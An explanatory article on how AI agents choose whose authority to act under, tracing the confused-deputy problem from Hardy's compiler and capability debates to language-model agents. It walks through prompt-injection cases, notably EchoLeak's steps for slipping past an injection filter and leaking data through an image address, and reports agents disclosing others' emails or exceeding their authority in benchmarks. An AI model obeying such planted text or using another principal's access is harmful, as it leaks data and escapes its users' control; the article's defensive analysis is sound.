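# Whose authority an AI agent acts under, and how its actions are tied to its identity

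## What is the difference between doing the right thing and doing it under the right authority?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as reading files, sending email, querying a database or paying an invoice. It nearly always acts for somebody, and it needs somebody's access to do so. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which files and services, and its basic concepts date from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. AI agents make its questions harder because one agent may work for many people, hold access from several of them, and choose how to pursue a goal that its user may have stated in a single sentence.

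For example, Alice, who works in sales, might ask her company's office agent to send the customer list to the company's auditor. She is allowed to read the list and to send it to the auditor. The agent also works for the finance director, so it holds the director's access as well as Alice's. The director can open the customer list too, along with the payroll and the customers' bank details. The agent should use Alice's access to fetch the file because the request is hers, even though the auditor would get the same list if it used the director's.

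An action and the authority behind it can each be right or wrong. A principal is a person, organisation or program in whose name a request is made and whose rights the receiving system checks. Authority is what a principal may do, and what that principal has allowed an agent to do. Alice and the finance director are both principals, and the agent can act under the authority of either.

| | Under Alice's authority (right) | Under the finance director's authority (wrong) |
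|---|---|---|
| Right action | The agent opens the customer list with Alice's access and sends it to the auditor. | The agent opens the same list with the director's access and sends it to the same auditor. |
| Wrong action | The agent uses Alice's access but sends the list to last year's auditor. | The agent uses the director's access and sends the auditor the customers' bank details, which Alice may not see. |

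Sending the list to last year's auditor is an ordinary mistake that Alice could have made herself with the same access. Sending the bank details is clearly a breach. The difficult case is when the agent uses the director's access to send the right list to the right auditor, because everything that Alice and the auditor can see is correct.

### Why a correct result does not settle the matter

Suppose Alice had changed departments that morning and lost her access to the customer list. A request in her name would have failed, but the same request in the director's name would have succeeded, and the list would still have gone out. The file server checked the director's rights, which cover almost everything, when it should have checked Alice's. Access control therefore did not ensure that Alice was allowed to have the list; she just happened to still have access on the day she asked.

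That one delivery did no harm, since Alice had a right to the file, the auditor had a right to receive it, and nobody learned anything they should not have. But the director never agreed to it, and the server's log now shows the director opening a file they never asked for. Anyone who judges the agent only by what it delivers will leave the arrangement in place until Alice asks for something that only the director may see.

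Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. The user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations. Different routes to the same goal touch different resources, so permission for one route need not cover another. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. The report may be the same either way, but the hosted route passes the records to another party, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it. Having a tool that can do the job does not authorise the agent to use it.

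*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a definition in which an action's legitimacy depends on its context. That context consists of the user's prompt, what the agent has done and observed so far, its memory, the state of the systems around it, which sources the system has authenticated, and who has permission to reach what. The same action can therefore be legitimate in one run and a violation in another. Deleting a certain file, for example, is routine cleanup in one context and destruction of data in another. Inspecting the action alone cannot distinguish the two cases, just as the email to the auditor is the same whichever access the agent used to get the attachment. The definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing which inputs led the agent to act, and the paper treats that knowledge as an idealised function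 that nobody may ever implement perfectly.

*μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents shared by several people. Its tool frameworks accept the agent's declaration of who is making a request without verifying the speaker, so an agent can pass an outcome-based test while calling a tool under another user's name. The researchers counted business-tool calls in which the declared requester or the scope of the call conflicted with what the speaker intended and had authority for, separately from plain errors about who was speaking. Such calls occurred in 21.81% to 71.81% of the episodes in which agents had tools.

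A shared voice conversation is a demanding setting, so those figures probably overstate the problem for an agent that takes typed requests from one user at a time. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports lower rates on AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 executable tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents acted outside their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure, with no attacker involved, than under prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions from its principal.

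*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, counts an action as authorised only if its authority traces back to the user. Neither finished groundwork nor agreement among the agents can replace the user's permission. In ordinary work, the pressure to act without that permission often comes from a job being nearly done. When an agent has found a list, attached it and drafted the email, sending looks like the obvious next step, but it still requires the user's permission.

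### Choosing the authority and recording the actor

The director's name in the server's log points to a further problem, identity binding, which means tying an act to the agent that performed it and, through the agent, to whoever is accountable for it. This is separate from authority selection, which means deciding whose rights a request draws on. Either can fail while the other works perfectly, so giving an agent a good ID does not ensure that it is under control.

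In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a set of agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Each agent had a name, an owner and its own machine, and everyone knew which agent was which. The agents still carried out most requests from people who did not own them. One researcher accused an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, of breaching privacy, said that time was running out, and asked for a list of all the emails since the day before. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the contents of nine emails when asked. Because the researchers were deliberately looking for failures, the study shows that such failures happen but gives little indication of how often. A stronger ID for Ash would not have helped, because an ID lets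 others identify an agent but doesn't determine whose requests it should carry out.

Now suppose Alice gives the office agent her password. The agent logs in as Alice, opens the list with her rights and sends it to the auditor as she asked, so it acts under the right authority. But the log shows that Alice opened the file at 14:02, just as it would if she had opened it herself. If the agent had sent the list to last year's auditor, Alice could not have shown that the mistake wasn't hers, and the company could not have told which program to repair or switch off.

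*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, to one instance of an agent, or to the agent's actions. An agent instance is a single running copy with its own user, history and tools, so two instances of the same model can behave differently. Chan and colleagues mean the legal identity of a person or company, and they compare the arrangement to licence plates and registries, which associate cars with drivers. This covers only part of what an investigator needs in the case of Alice's password, where the log already leads to a legal person but not to the agent. A complete binding links the action to the agent instance, and the instance to whoever is responsible for it.

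### The basic concepts of access control

Both problems fit a model that predates AI agents by decades. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) describe principals that make requests and a guard in front of each object (a file, a device, a running process) that grants or refuses them. Authentication establishes who made the request, and authorisation establishes whether that principal may have what it asks for. The guard usually consults the object's access control list, which names the principals that may use the object and the operations open to each.

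*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal in its glossary as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". The "thus" is based on the assumption that whoever holds the rights is also the one to hold to account for using them. This is harmless when a user, Alice, is at her own keyboard. But when an agent accesses a file for her, it acts using her rights, and a system that can record only one name has to leave out either the holder of the rights or the agent that acted.

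An agent can act for Alice by delegation or by impersonation. In delegation, the receiving system can see that the agent is a separate actor. In impersonation, it cannot tell the agent's actions from Alice's, as happens when they share a password. To avoid sharing passwords, many systems issue access tokens, which are usually short-lived credentials that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. If Alice gives the agent a token that lasts an hour and permits only reading the customer list, the agent can do nothing else with it, even if Alice herself has broader access. A narrow scope limits the damage from a mistake, but it does not establish who is acting. A token may carry Alice's name alone or the agent's name as well, depending on how the issuing system applies OAuth, the common standard for such tokens.

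### "Says", "speaks for" and "for"

A request may reach a server through several machines that are not equally trustworthy, so Lampson and colleagues wanted the server to be able to identify the source as "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just "Abadi". Their logic for this needs only a few expressions.

"A says s" means the system may proceed as though principal A had made the statement s, which can be a claim or a request. A need not be present and may never have seen s.

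"A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says something, the system may assume that B says it too. An encryption key speaks for its owner in this sense, and a terminal speaks for the person sitting at it. Alice can make B speak for her by saying that B does. This is called a handoff, and it describes well what happens when she gives an agent her password. The agent now speaks for Alice, so from "Agent says: read the list" the server concludes "Alice says: read the list", which no longer mentions the agent. Lampson and colleagues advise handing off an authority only to someone you trust with it as much as you trust yourself.

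Quoting is much weaker. "B quoting A", written B | A, says s when B says that A says s. It does not follow that A said anything, because B could be mistaken or lying.

"B for A" is B acting on A's behalf with A's authorisation, and it takes a statement from each side:

- Alice says: when the agent quotes me, it speaks for "Agent for Alice".
- The agent, quoting Alice, says the same.

Alice's statement delegates authority to the agent, and without it the agent is only quoting her. The agent's statement accepts the delegation. Lampson and colleagues require this acceptance because a request from "Agent for Alice" uses the agent's authority as well as hers, "hence both must consent", and a program should not add its own authority to a request by accident. They also make the delegation expire after a short time, say 30 minutes, after which the agent has to ask Alice's side to renew it.

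*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the difference between quoting and authorised delegation with a file server that receives a request from an agent. Without certificates, the agent signs a message saying that Alice wants the customer list. The server can verify the signature, which is evidence that the message came from the agent, but not that Alice has any connection to the agent. The server can only look for "Agent quoting Alice" on the file's access control list, and if it finds that entry, it is relying on the agent's word. Abadi and colleagues consider this hardly satisfactory as a general method. With certificates, Alice first signs a statement that the agent is her delegate, and the agent presents that statement with its request. The server can then establish that the request comes from "Agent for Alice".

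Because the server knows both names, it can base its decision on the pair. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even though the user has logged in there. Similarly, Alice's company could let her delete customer records herself but refuse the same operation to "Agent for Alice". The certificate proves that Alice took on the agent, but the server must still rely on the agent's claim that she asked for this list today.

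"Agent for Alice" identifies both the actor and the person whose rights it is using. Impersonation removes the agent's name and leaves only Alice's. When an agent selects the wrong authority, its own name stays but Alice's is replaced by someone else's, such as the finance director's. A request from "Agent for Director" to read the customer list can have valid certificates and correctly identify the agent that sent it, yet still be wrong because the director never made it.

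Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1994), in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, put the theory into a working system and had to decide how a program with several authorities should indicate which one it is using. They considered a "working authority" that a program sets once and that then applies to everything it sends, much like user identities in Unix. They instead made the program name the principal for each message. Under that design, the office agent could not use the director's access just because that access was switched on, but it could still name the director when it should have named Alice. A program that someone has led into that error is a confused deputy, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this old problem as the clearest way to understand how authorisation fails in agents.

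## How does a program come to use the wrong principal's authority?

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a customer's request wiped out the company's billing information. The request went to a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

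### Hardy's compiler

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file for its optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler wrote those to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files licence", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

The billing file, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

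Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority because the user ran it, and Tymshare's through the licence. It should have used the licence only for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. But the programmers had no way to specify which authority a request should use, so the operating system opened the file if either one allowed it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines this formally. A privilege (o, r) is the right r over the object o. A deputy D is confused when a user U lacks (o, r), D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a result. The overwriting of the billing file fits this definition, but so does the compiler's ordinary work, because users cannot write to the statistics file and every compilation causes the compiler to do so. In the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), Alan Karp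 defines a confused deputy more briefly as one that uses its own permissions on a resource that someone else designated. His definition includes the write to BILL, which the user designated, and correctly excludes the write to STAT, which the compiler's own code designated.

### Why the obvious repairs fail

The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could have refused to write to (SYSX)BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

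Hardy points out that the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when Tymshare added the licence, though nobody had changed the code. To notice the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Refining the operating system's rules did not help either. Each clause that let programs open more files made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke some legitimate program. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file.

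Tymshare eventually added a system call to "switch hats" that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority, and the operating system would refuse if that file was BILL. The call fixed the compiler, and it is close to the rule in Taos that a program names a principal for each message. But some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were spread across the system.

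### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is entitled to enter. In Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

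A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler writes statistics through a capability it holds to the statistics file, and writes debugging output through a capability the user supplies, so it needs no file names. To overwrite the billing file, the user would have to supply a capability to it, which the user does not have.

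Unix has something similar in the file descriptor, a handle to an open file. University of Texas lecture slides on the confused deputy use it to fix the compiler. A launcher program with few rights of its own opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher cannot open the billing file, it has no descriptor to pass on.

*Capability Myths Demolished* answers three common objections to capabilities, the first of which is that they are just access control lists in another form. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is one column and a set of capabilities is one row, so the two seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how rights change over time and how programs refer to files. With access lists, the file's name and the permission to use it reach the compiler separately,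 so the compiler can combine a file name from one party with another party's permission.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later proved that access control and capabilities differ. It defines a small programming language with two sets of rules. The access-control rules allow everything that the capability rules allow, and more. Under access control, a program may obtain and pass on a reference to a file that it cannot write, and the system intervenes only when the program tries to write. The capability rules stop the program from obtaining the reference, so Hardy's user would have had no reference to give the compiler.

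Another objection to capabilities is that anyone who holds one can pass it to anyone else. In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, Alice can send Bob a capability only if she already holds a capability to reach him, so an administrator can keep two programs apart by never connecting them. This defence does not apply to capabilities that are plain strings of characters, because people can copy them wherever they can copy text.

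The last objection is that nobody can take a capability back, but Alice can make Bob's access revocable by giving him access to a forwarder, a small program that relays his messages to the resource. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob loses his access, and so does everyone he passed it to.

### When a third party chooses the name

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) makes the stronger claim that access lists cannot decide correctly once an interaction involves more than two principals. It argues that the system loses information it needs as messages pass from one party to the next. That June, Close illustrated the problem on a web-standards mailing list with the example of a photo site, a printing site and a storage service that both sites use.

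The photo site asks the printing site to start a job. The printing site creates an empty file on the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address. The photo site then tells the storage service to copy photo 123 to that address. But a malicious printing site can reply with the address of photo 456, which belongs to the photo site. The storage service checks and finds that the photo site has permission to write to photo 456, so it overwrites one of the user's pictures with another.

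Ian Hickson objected that the photo site should not have trusted an address from a potentially hostile site. Close asked what check the photo site should have made. It could compare the address with a list of its own photos, but that is like having the compiler check for BILL by name, and it would miss any other file the photo site can write to.

Close's remedy is the web-key, a web address that contains an unguessable secret and grants access to whoever has it. The printing site would then not know the address of photo 456, so it could not send it. But a web-key is a string of characters, so it is easy to copy and pass on.

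Close's claim holds when the service checks only the immediate sender's rights against the access list, but it is too strong for access lists in general. The photo site could tell the storage service that the printing site chose the destination, and the service could then check the printing site's rights as well. Lampson and colleagues' "quoting" can express such a request. This requires every program along the way to keep a correct record of who supplied each address.

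If the deputy logged in as whoever made the request, it would get all of that person's authority, though this may seem simpler. A deputy that needed one of Alice's files could do everything she can, just as the office agent could when she gave it her password. *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) calls this a gross violation of the principle that a program should have only the authority it needs.

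### Forged requests on the web

*ACLs Don't* cites cross-site request forgery as an attack that exploits this weakness. Filippo Valsorda's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025) gives an example in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send the attacker money:

1. Alice logs in to her bank. The bank's site gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies her session, and the browser attaches it to later requests to the bank.
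2. She then visits the attacker's page. It contains a form addressed to the bank's payment page, with hidden fields that name the attacker as the recipient and 1,000,000 as the amount.
3. The page submits the form, and Alice's browser sends it to the bank with her cookie attached.
4. The bank finds a valid cookie for Alice's session and makes the payment.

The attacker never sees the cookie. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because the browser acts both for Alice and for the sites whose pages it displays. The cookie is ambient authority, since the browser adds it to requests no matter who caused them.

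The classic defence is for the bank to put an unguessable token in its payment form and reject any request without it. Waterken treats this as a move towards explicit authority, since the request now has to include a secret the attacker does not have. According to Valsorda, the main drawback is that developers have to add tokens to all their forms.

Valsorda instead recommends checking the Sec-Fetch-Site header, in which the browser indicates whether a request came from the same site. All major browsers have supported it since 2023. The server can then reject requests from other sites that would change anything. Go's standard library added such a check in 2025, and Simon Willison's weblog describes replacing tokens with the header in Datasette, a web application, in 2026.

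The header shows that a server can keep using ambient cookies and still block this attack if the browser supplies the missing information. This works because a bank can refuse almost every payment request that comes from another site. It would not help in Close's printing example, where the sites are meant to cooperate and the harmful request comes from the photo site itself.

### One customer's role, used for another

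AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes the same error in cloud computing. A company hires a vendor, Example Corp, to monitor its spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The company creates a role (a set of permissions that another party can take on) in its AWS account, lets Example Corp use it, and gives Example Corp the role's identifier. Another customer of Example Corp learns or guesses this identifier, which is not secret, and gives it to Example Corp as its own. Example Corp then takes on the role and gives that customer access to the first company's resources. AWS had checked that Example Corp could use the role, but the request didn't indicate which customer it was for.

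AWS's remedy is an "external ID". Example Corp assigns each customer a unique value and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. If the first company's value is 12345, that company sets its role to accept only requests with 12345. A request Example Corp makes for the other customer carries 67890, so AWS refuses it. This is still an access list, but it also checks which customer the deputy is acting for.

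The remedy depends on vendors handling the values correctly. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* reports a test of 90 vendors, carried out in 2019 or later, in which 37% had implemented the external ID incorrectly. Another 15% had a correct user interface, but their servers accepted an altered value. These figures are too old to indicate how many vendors are vulnerable now, but they show that the remedy was easy to get wrong.

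AWS made a similar mistake in AppSync, a service for building programming interfaces. AppSync was supposed to reject roles from other customers' accounts. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) found that the check failed when a request spelled the field name "serviceRoleArn" all in lower case, so an attacker could have made AppSync use another customer's role. AWS fixed the flaw within five days, and its bulletin says that logs going back to the launch of the service showed no affected customers. An attack would have been hard to detect because the victim's log entry would have named only AppSync, not whoever was behind the request.

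### The case for access lists

Many security specialists were not convinced by the case for capabilities. The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003, and the IEEE's security symposium rejected *ACLs Don't* in 2009.

Jerry Leichter, whose criticisms appear in a 2015 reply by Bill Frantz, argued that *Capability Myths Demolished* compares sophisticated capability systems with basic access lists. Designers can extend access lists too. The VMS operating system, for example, combined a file's own list with lists for the process, the group and the whole system, so access could depend on which program was running. Frantz replied that the paper doesn't rely on extended capabilities, since systems with the same kind existed in the 1970s.

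Leichter also thought the paper used examples that favour capabilities. His counterexample is a rule that only people working in Area 51 may open a certain file. An access list suits this rule because the system can check who works there each time someone asks for the file. A capability would keep working after its holder left, unless someone remembered to revoke it.

In the same discussion, Peter Gutmann complained more broadly that anyone can "demolish" myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. But elaborate access checks have also worked poorly in practice. Java's Security Manager based its decisions on the whole chain of code that had led to a request. Ron Pressler (2021), of Oracle, wrote that this had seemed better, but that 25 years of experience showed otherwise. He said the approach was so hard to get right that people either avoided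 it or used it incorrectly and believed they were safe. Adam Barth said in 2009 that he knew of no experiment that could settle the argument between the two models. Praetorian's figures do not settle it, since they measure errors in one remedy and do not compare it with capabilities.

Capabilities also make it harder to establish who did what. A capability works for whoever holds it, so the system does not have to identify the holder. In 2009 Miller called this the one criticism of capabilities that nobody had refuted, and proposed a design called Horton to answer it.

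### Misusing a capability that the program properly holds

Even without ambient authority, a program can choose the wrong capability. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door. A program that does this is as vulnerable as Hardy's compiler, so programs have to keep track of what each capability is for. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) adds that capabilities handle the classic case of a single request, but a multi-step program may hold authority from several unrelated sources at once.

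A program can also choose the right capability and still do what an attacker wants. Rajani and colleagues consider a program safe from confused-deputy attacks if, for every resource the attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot influence what ends up there or could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities ensure this in Hardy's case, but not when a web server writes an attacker's text into a database that the attacker cannot reach directly. The server properly holds the capability and uses it on the right database, but the attacker determines what it writes.

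Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent all such attacks only under very strong restrictions. Broadly, privileged code must not already hold a capability to anything the attacker wants to change, which would exclude almost every useful program. Their alternative tracks where each value came from and stops less trusted sources from influencing more trusted resources. This prevents every attack in their model, but it slows programs down, and programmers have to mark exceptions. Hardy's billing file would need an exception, because a user's bill legitimately depends on the program the user submits.

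Karp would not call the database case a confused deputy, since the attacker did not designate the database. The problem is still especially relevant to AI agents, because prompt injection can change what an agent does with access it properly holds.

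## Why do language-model agents act for the wrong person?

Hardy's compiler received a customer's source code through one input and the name of the debugging file through another, and it did not treat comments in the source code as instructions. A language model instead receives all its input as one text, and the surrounding software carries out some of its output as tool calls. Anything in the input can affect which calls the model makes, no matter who wrote it.

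*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, assembles the text its model reads. When a message arrives, a program on the host computer collects the chat history, the agent's skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) and the tools it may use, then calls the model. The agent can run programs on that computer. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw also adds several files to the text on every turn, including the agent's operating instructions and its notes on its user. The agent can edit these files, so if a stranger persuades it to add a sentence to one of them, that sentence can appear among the agent's own instructions on later turns.

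Developers of chat models mark in the text where the developer's instructions, the user's message and a tool's output begin, and train the model to treat these parts differently. But the markers are part of the same text, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

An agent that ignored everything except its user's own words would be safer, but it could do very little. To send Alice's customer list to the auditor, the office agent has to look up the auditor's address in the company directory. If the same directory entry also contains a line asking for the customers' bank details, the agent should not attach them. Zhou and Zhang describe this as the difference between influencing a decision and granting authority. The agent can use a trusted directory as evidence of who the approved recipient is, but not as permission to send that recipient anything more. The model has to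 make this distinction between sentences that may appear next to each other in the same plain English.

### The compiler and the model compared

| | Hardy's compiler | An agent driven by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| How a request arrives | The customer supplies a file name in a place meant for file names. | Requests, documents and tool results arrive in one text. |
| What the attacker has to know | The name of the billing file | Roughly what the agent can reach |
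| Who sets off the attack | The attacker, by running the compiler | Often the victim, by asking an ordinary question |
| What selects the authority | The operating system, which opens the file if either authority allows it | The model, which chooses a tool and with it whatever login the tool uses |
| Whether the attack repeats | The same file name works every time. | The same text may work once and fail the next time. |
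| Where a repair can go | The statement that opens the file | Training, instructions, or checks outside the model |

Hardy's user had to learn that a file called BILL existed. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read can instead describe the target in ordinary words, such as "any confidential project files", and leave the search to the model. The agent's skill at finding things for its user is equally useful to the attacker.

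Tymshare could fix its compiler because the mistake happened at a known place in the code, where the programmers could specify the customer's authority. In an agent, the choice of whose request to serve results from a calculation over the whole text. Developers therefore have no single line of code to correct, though they can make wrong choices rarer through training and careful instructions.

The agent still acts for two parties, however, and the system that checks its requests still finds that each one is authorised. Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to standards work on agent identity, gives a hypothetical example in SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026). A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the PDF lead the agent to change a customer's email address to one an attacker controls and then trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid, short-lived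 and narrow in scope, but the user did not ask for either action.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Researchers at the company Aim Security found a real case in January 2025, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, let an outsider extract a company's data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack step by step, which makes it possible to see whose authority each step used:

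1. The attacker emails an employee. This takes no special authority, since anyone can write to the company. The email reads like a business request to the employee, and this wording gets it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches with the employee's read access, as it should, and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
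3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from the material in front of it and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's authority supplied the data, but the attacker decided what to do with it.
4. The employee's own program, such as Outlook or Teams, displays the answer and tries to load the image automatically. A security policy blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker's instructions route the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy trusts.
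5. The Teams service requests the image from the attacker's server. It can do so because of Microsoft's trusted position, not the attacker's. The web address contains the data, so the attacker can read it in the server's log.

The employee never had to open the email or click on anything. The email also contained instructions for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

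Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak worked on a widely used product with several defences in place, but it is not known to have harmed anyone.

It also differs from the office agent that picks the finance director's login instead of Alice's. Copilot had the right login throughout, because it answered the employee's question with the employee's access. It went wrong when it began to serve a second request, from someone with no right to make one. This is a confused deputy by the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, because the attacker's message led Copilot to use its right to read files that the attacker could not read. Karp's definition requires the attacker to designate the resource, and the email did so only loosely, by describing the sort of information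 the attacker wanted.

Replacing Copilot's access with capabilities to the same files would not have stopped the leak, because the assistant needed to read those files for legitimate work. Less access would have reduced the damage, as would keeping outsiders' emails away from internal documents. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, but Copilot may then miss something relevant that a customer or supplier has written.

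A similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, became public in April 2026. Microsoft's patch closed one route by which data could leave, but Kale argues in SC Media that it did not address the underlying problem.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). One of Binance's AI tools played a part, but it is unclear how large.

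*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's account of the theft. In September a software engineer took part in a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. One of these computers held a token that let its holder deploy software. On 29 October the attackers logged on to the other computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program, and began moving the money.

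Binance did not describe any prompt injection. The attackers controlled the computer of an employee with access to the tool, so they may simply have sent it requests as that employee. Neither news report states whether Engineer B could have reached the other two computers without the tool. If B could, the attackers were using B's authority, and the tool merely made their work easier. If only the tool could reach them, it was a confused deputy, because it used its own authority for people who had no right to it, much as the compiler did. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. That fits the second explanation better, but a company would probably do the same after any break-in of this size.

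Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, regards the tool as the only new element in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that none of them "required a model". The theft is evidence that an internal agent gives an intruder one more program with access to other people's machines, but it is only weak evidence about how easily attackers can deceive a model.

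### Agents that run on their creator's credentials

An agent can also serve the wrong person when nobody has planted text or stolen a login. Suppose a finance director builds an agent to answer questions about budgets, connects it to the company's files by logging in once with their own account, and shares it with all the staff. Alice asks which customers tend to pay late, and the agent opens the customers' bank details while looking for the answer.

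Alice has not attacked anything, and she may not know that these records are closed to her. The file server receives only the director's login, so it checks the director's rights, and the company's rules that treat Alice differently have no effect. Whether she sees the bank details depends on the agent's instructions and on the model's judgement about what to include in its answer. Tymshare's licence had the same weakness, because it let the compiler write to its directory no matter which customer was running the compiler.

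The arrangement is popular because the creator sets up access once, and colleagues can then ask questions without connecting their own accounts. Giving each user separate access would restore the server's checks, provided the company issues and handles the tokens properly.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls sharing people's credentials with agents the most pressing security threat to these systems. Members of the foundation, which maintains standards for digital identity, reported cases from their own work. Private equity firms examined possible acquisitions using assistants that logged in to email and document systems as one of the partners. Insurers had agents that decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. Some companies stored agent tokens that remained valid for four months.

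These are members' observations, so they show that the practice exists in firms with a lot to lose, but not how common it is. The examples also do not establish that several people were instructing the same agent. An agent that holds a partner's login risks serving the wrong person when colleagues, customers or strangers can also reach it. The foundation attributes much of the practice to haste. Identity teams told it that they had days, rather than months, to connect agents to company systems, and reusing existing keys was the quickest way.

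A personal agent becomes a shared one when its owner adds it to a group chat. According to Shapira and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent on its owner's computer has default access to all the files, credentials and services there. OpenClaw's security guidance warns that its agents are not meant for multiple users, but the software can still connect them to group channels.

### Whose instructions are supposed to count

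AI companies have written rules for models that receive instructions from several sources, and OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. In the version from late 2025, a small set of OpenAI rules that nobody else can override comes first. OpenAI's other system-level instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built a product on the model, and then those of the user. Default behaviours that developers and users may change come last. Quoted text, attached files and tool results have no authority of their own, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can give them authority, for example by telling the model to follow the steps in a particular file.

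Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. A principal here is someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, whereas in access control it is someone whose rights the system checks. Claude should generally trust the three in that order, though not strictly. For example, an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not obey them but should take into account that the email contains them.

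Under either document, Copilot should have ignored the instructions in the EchoLeak email. Neither ranking alone settles the case of the shared budget agent, because Alice and the finance director are both users. The constitution allows for users with authority over different matters, such as one who is in charge of a project's design and another who allocates its resources. But to apply this, the model needs the operator to specify who holds which authority, and it needs a reliable way to tell who is writing.

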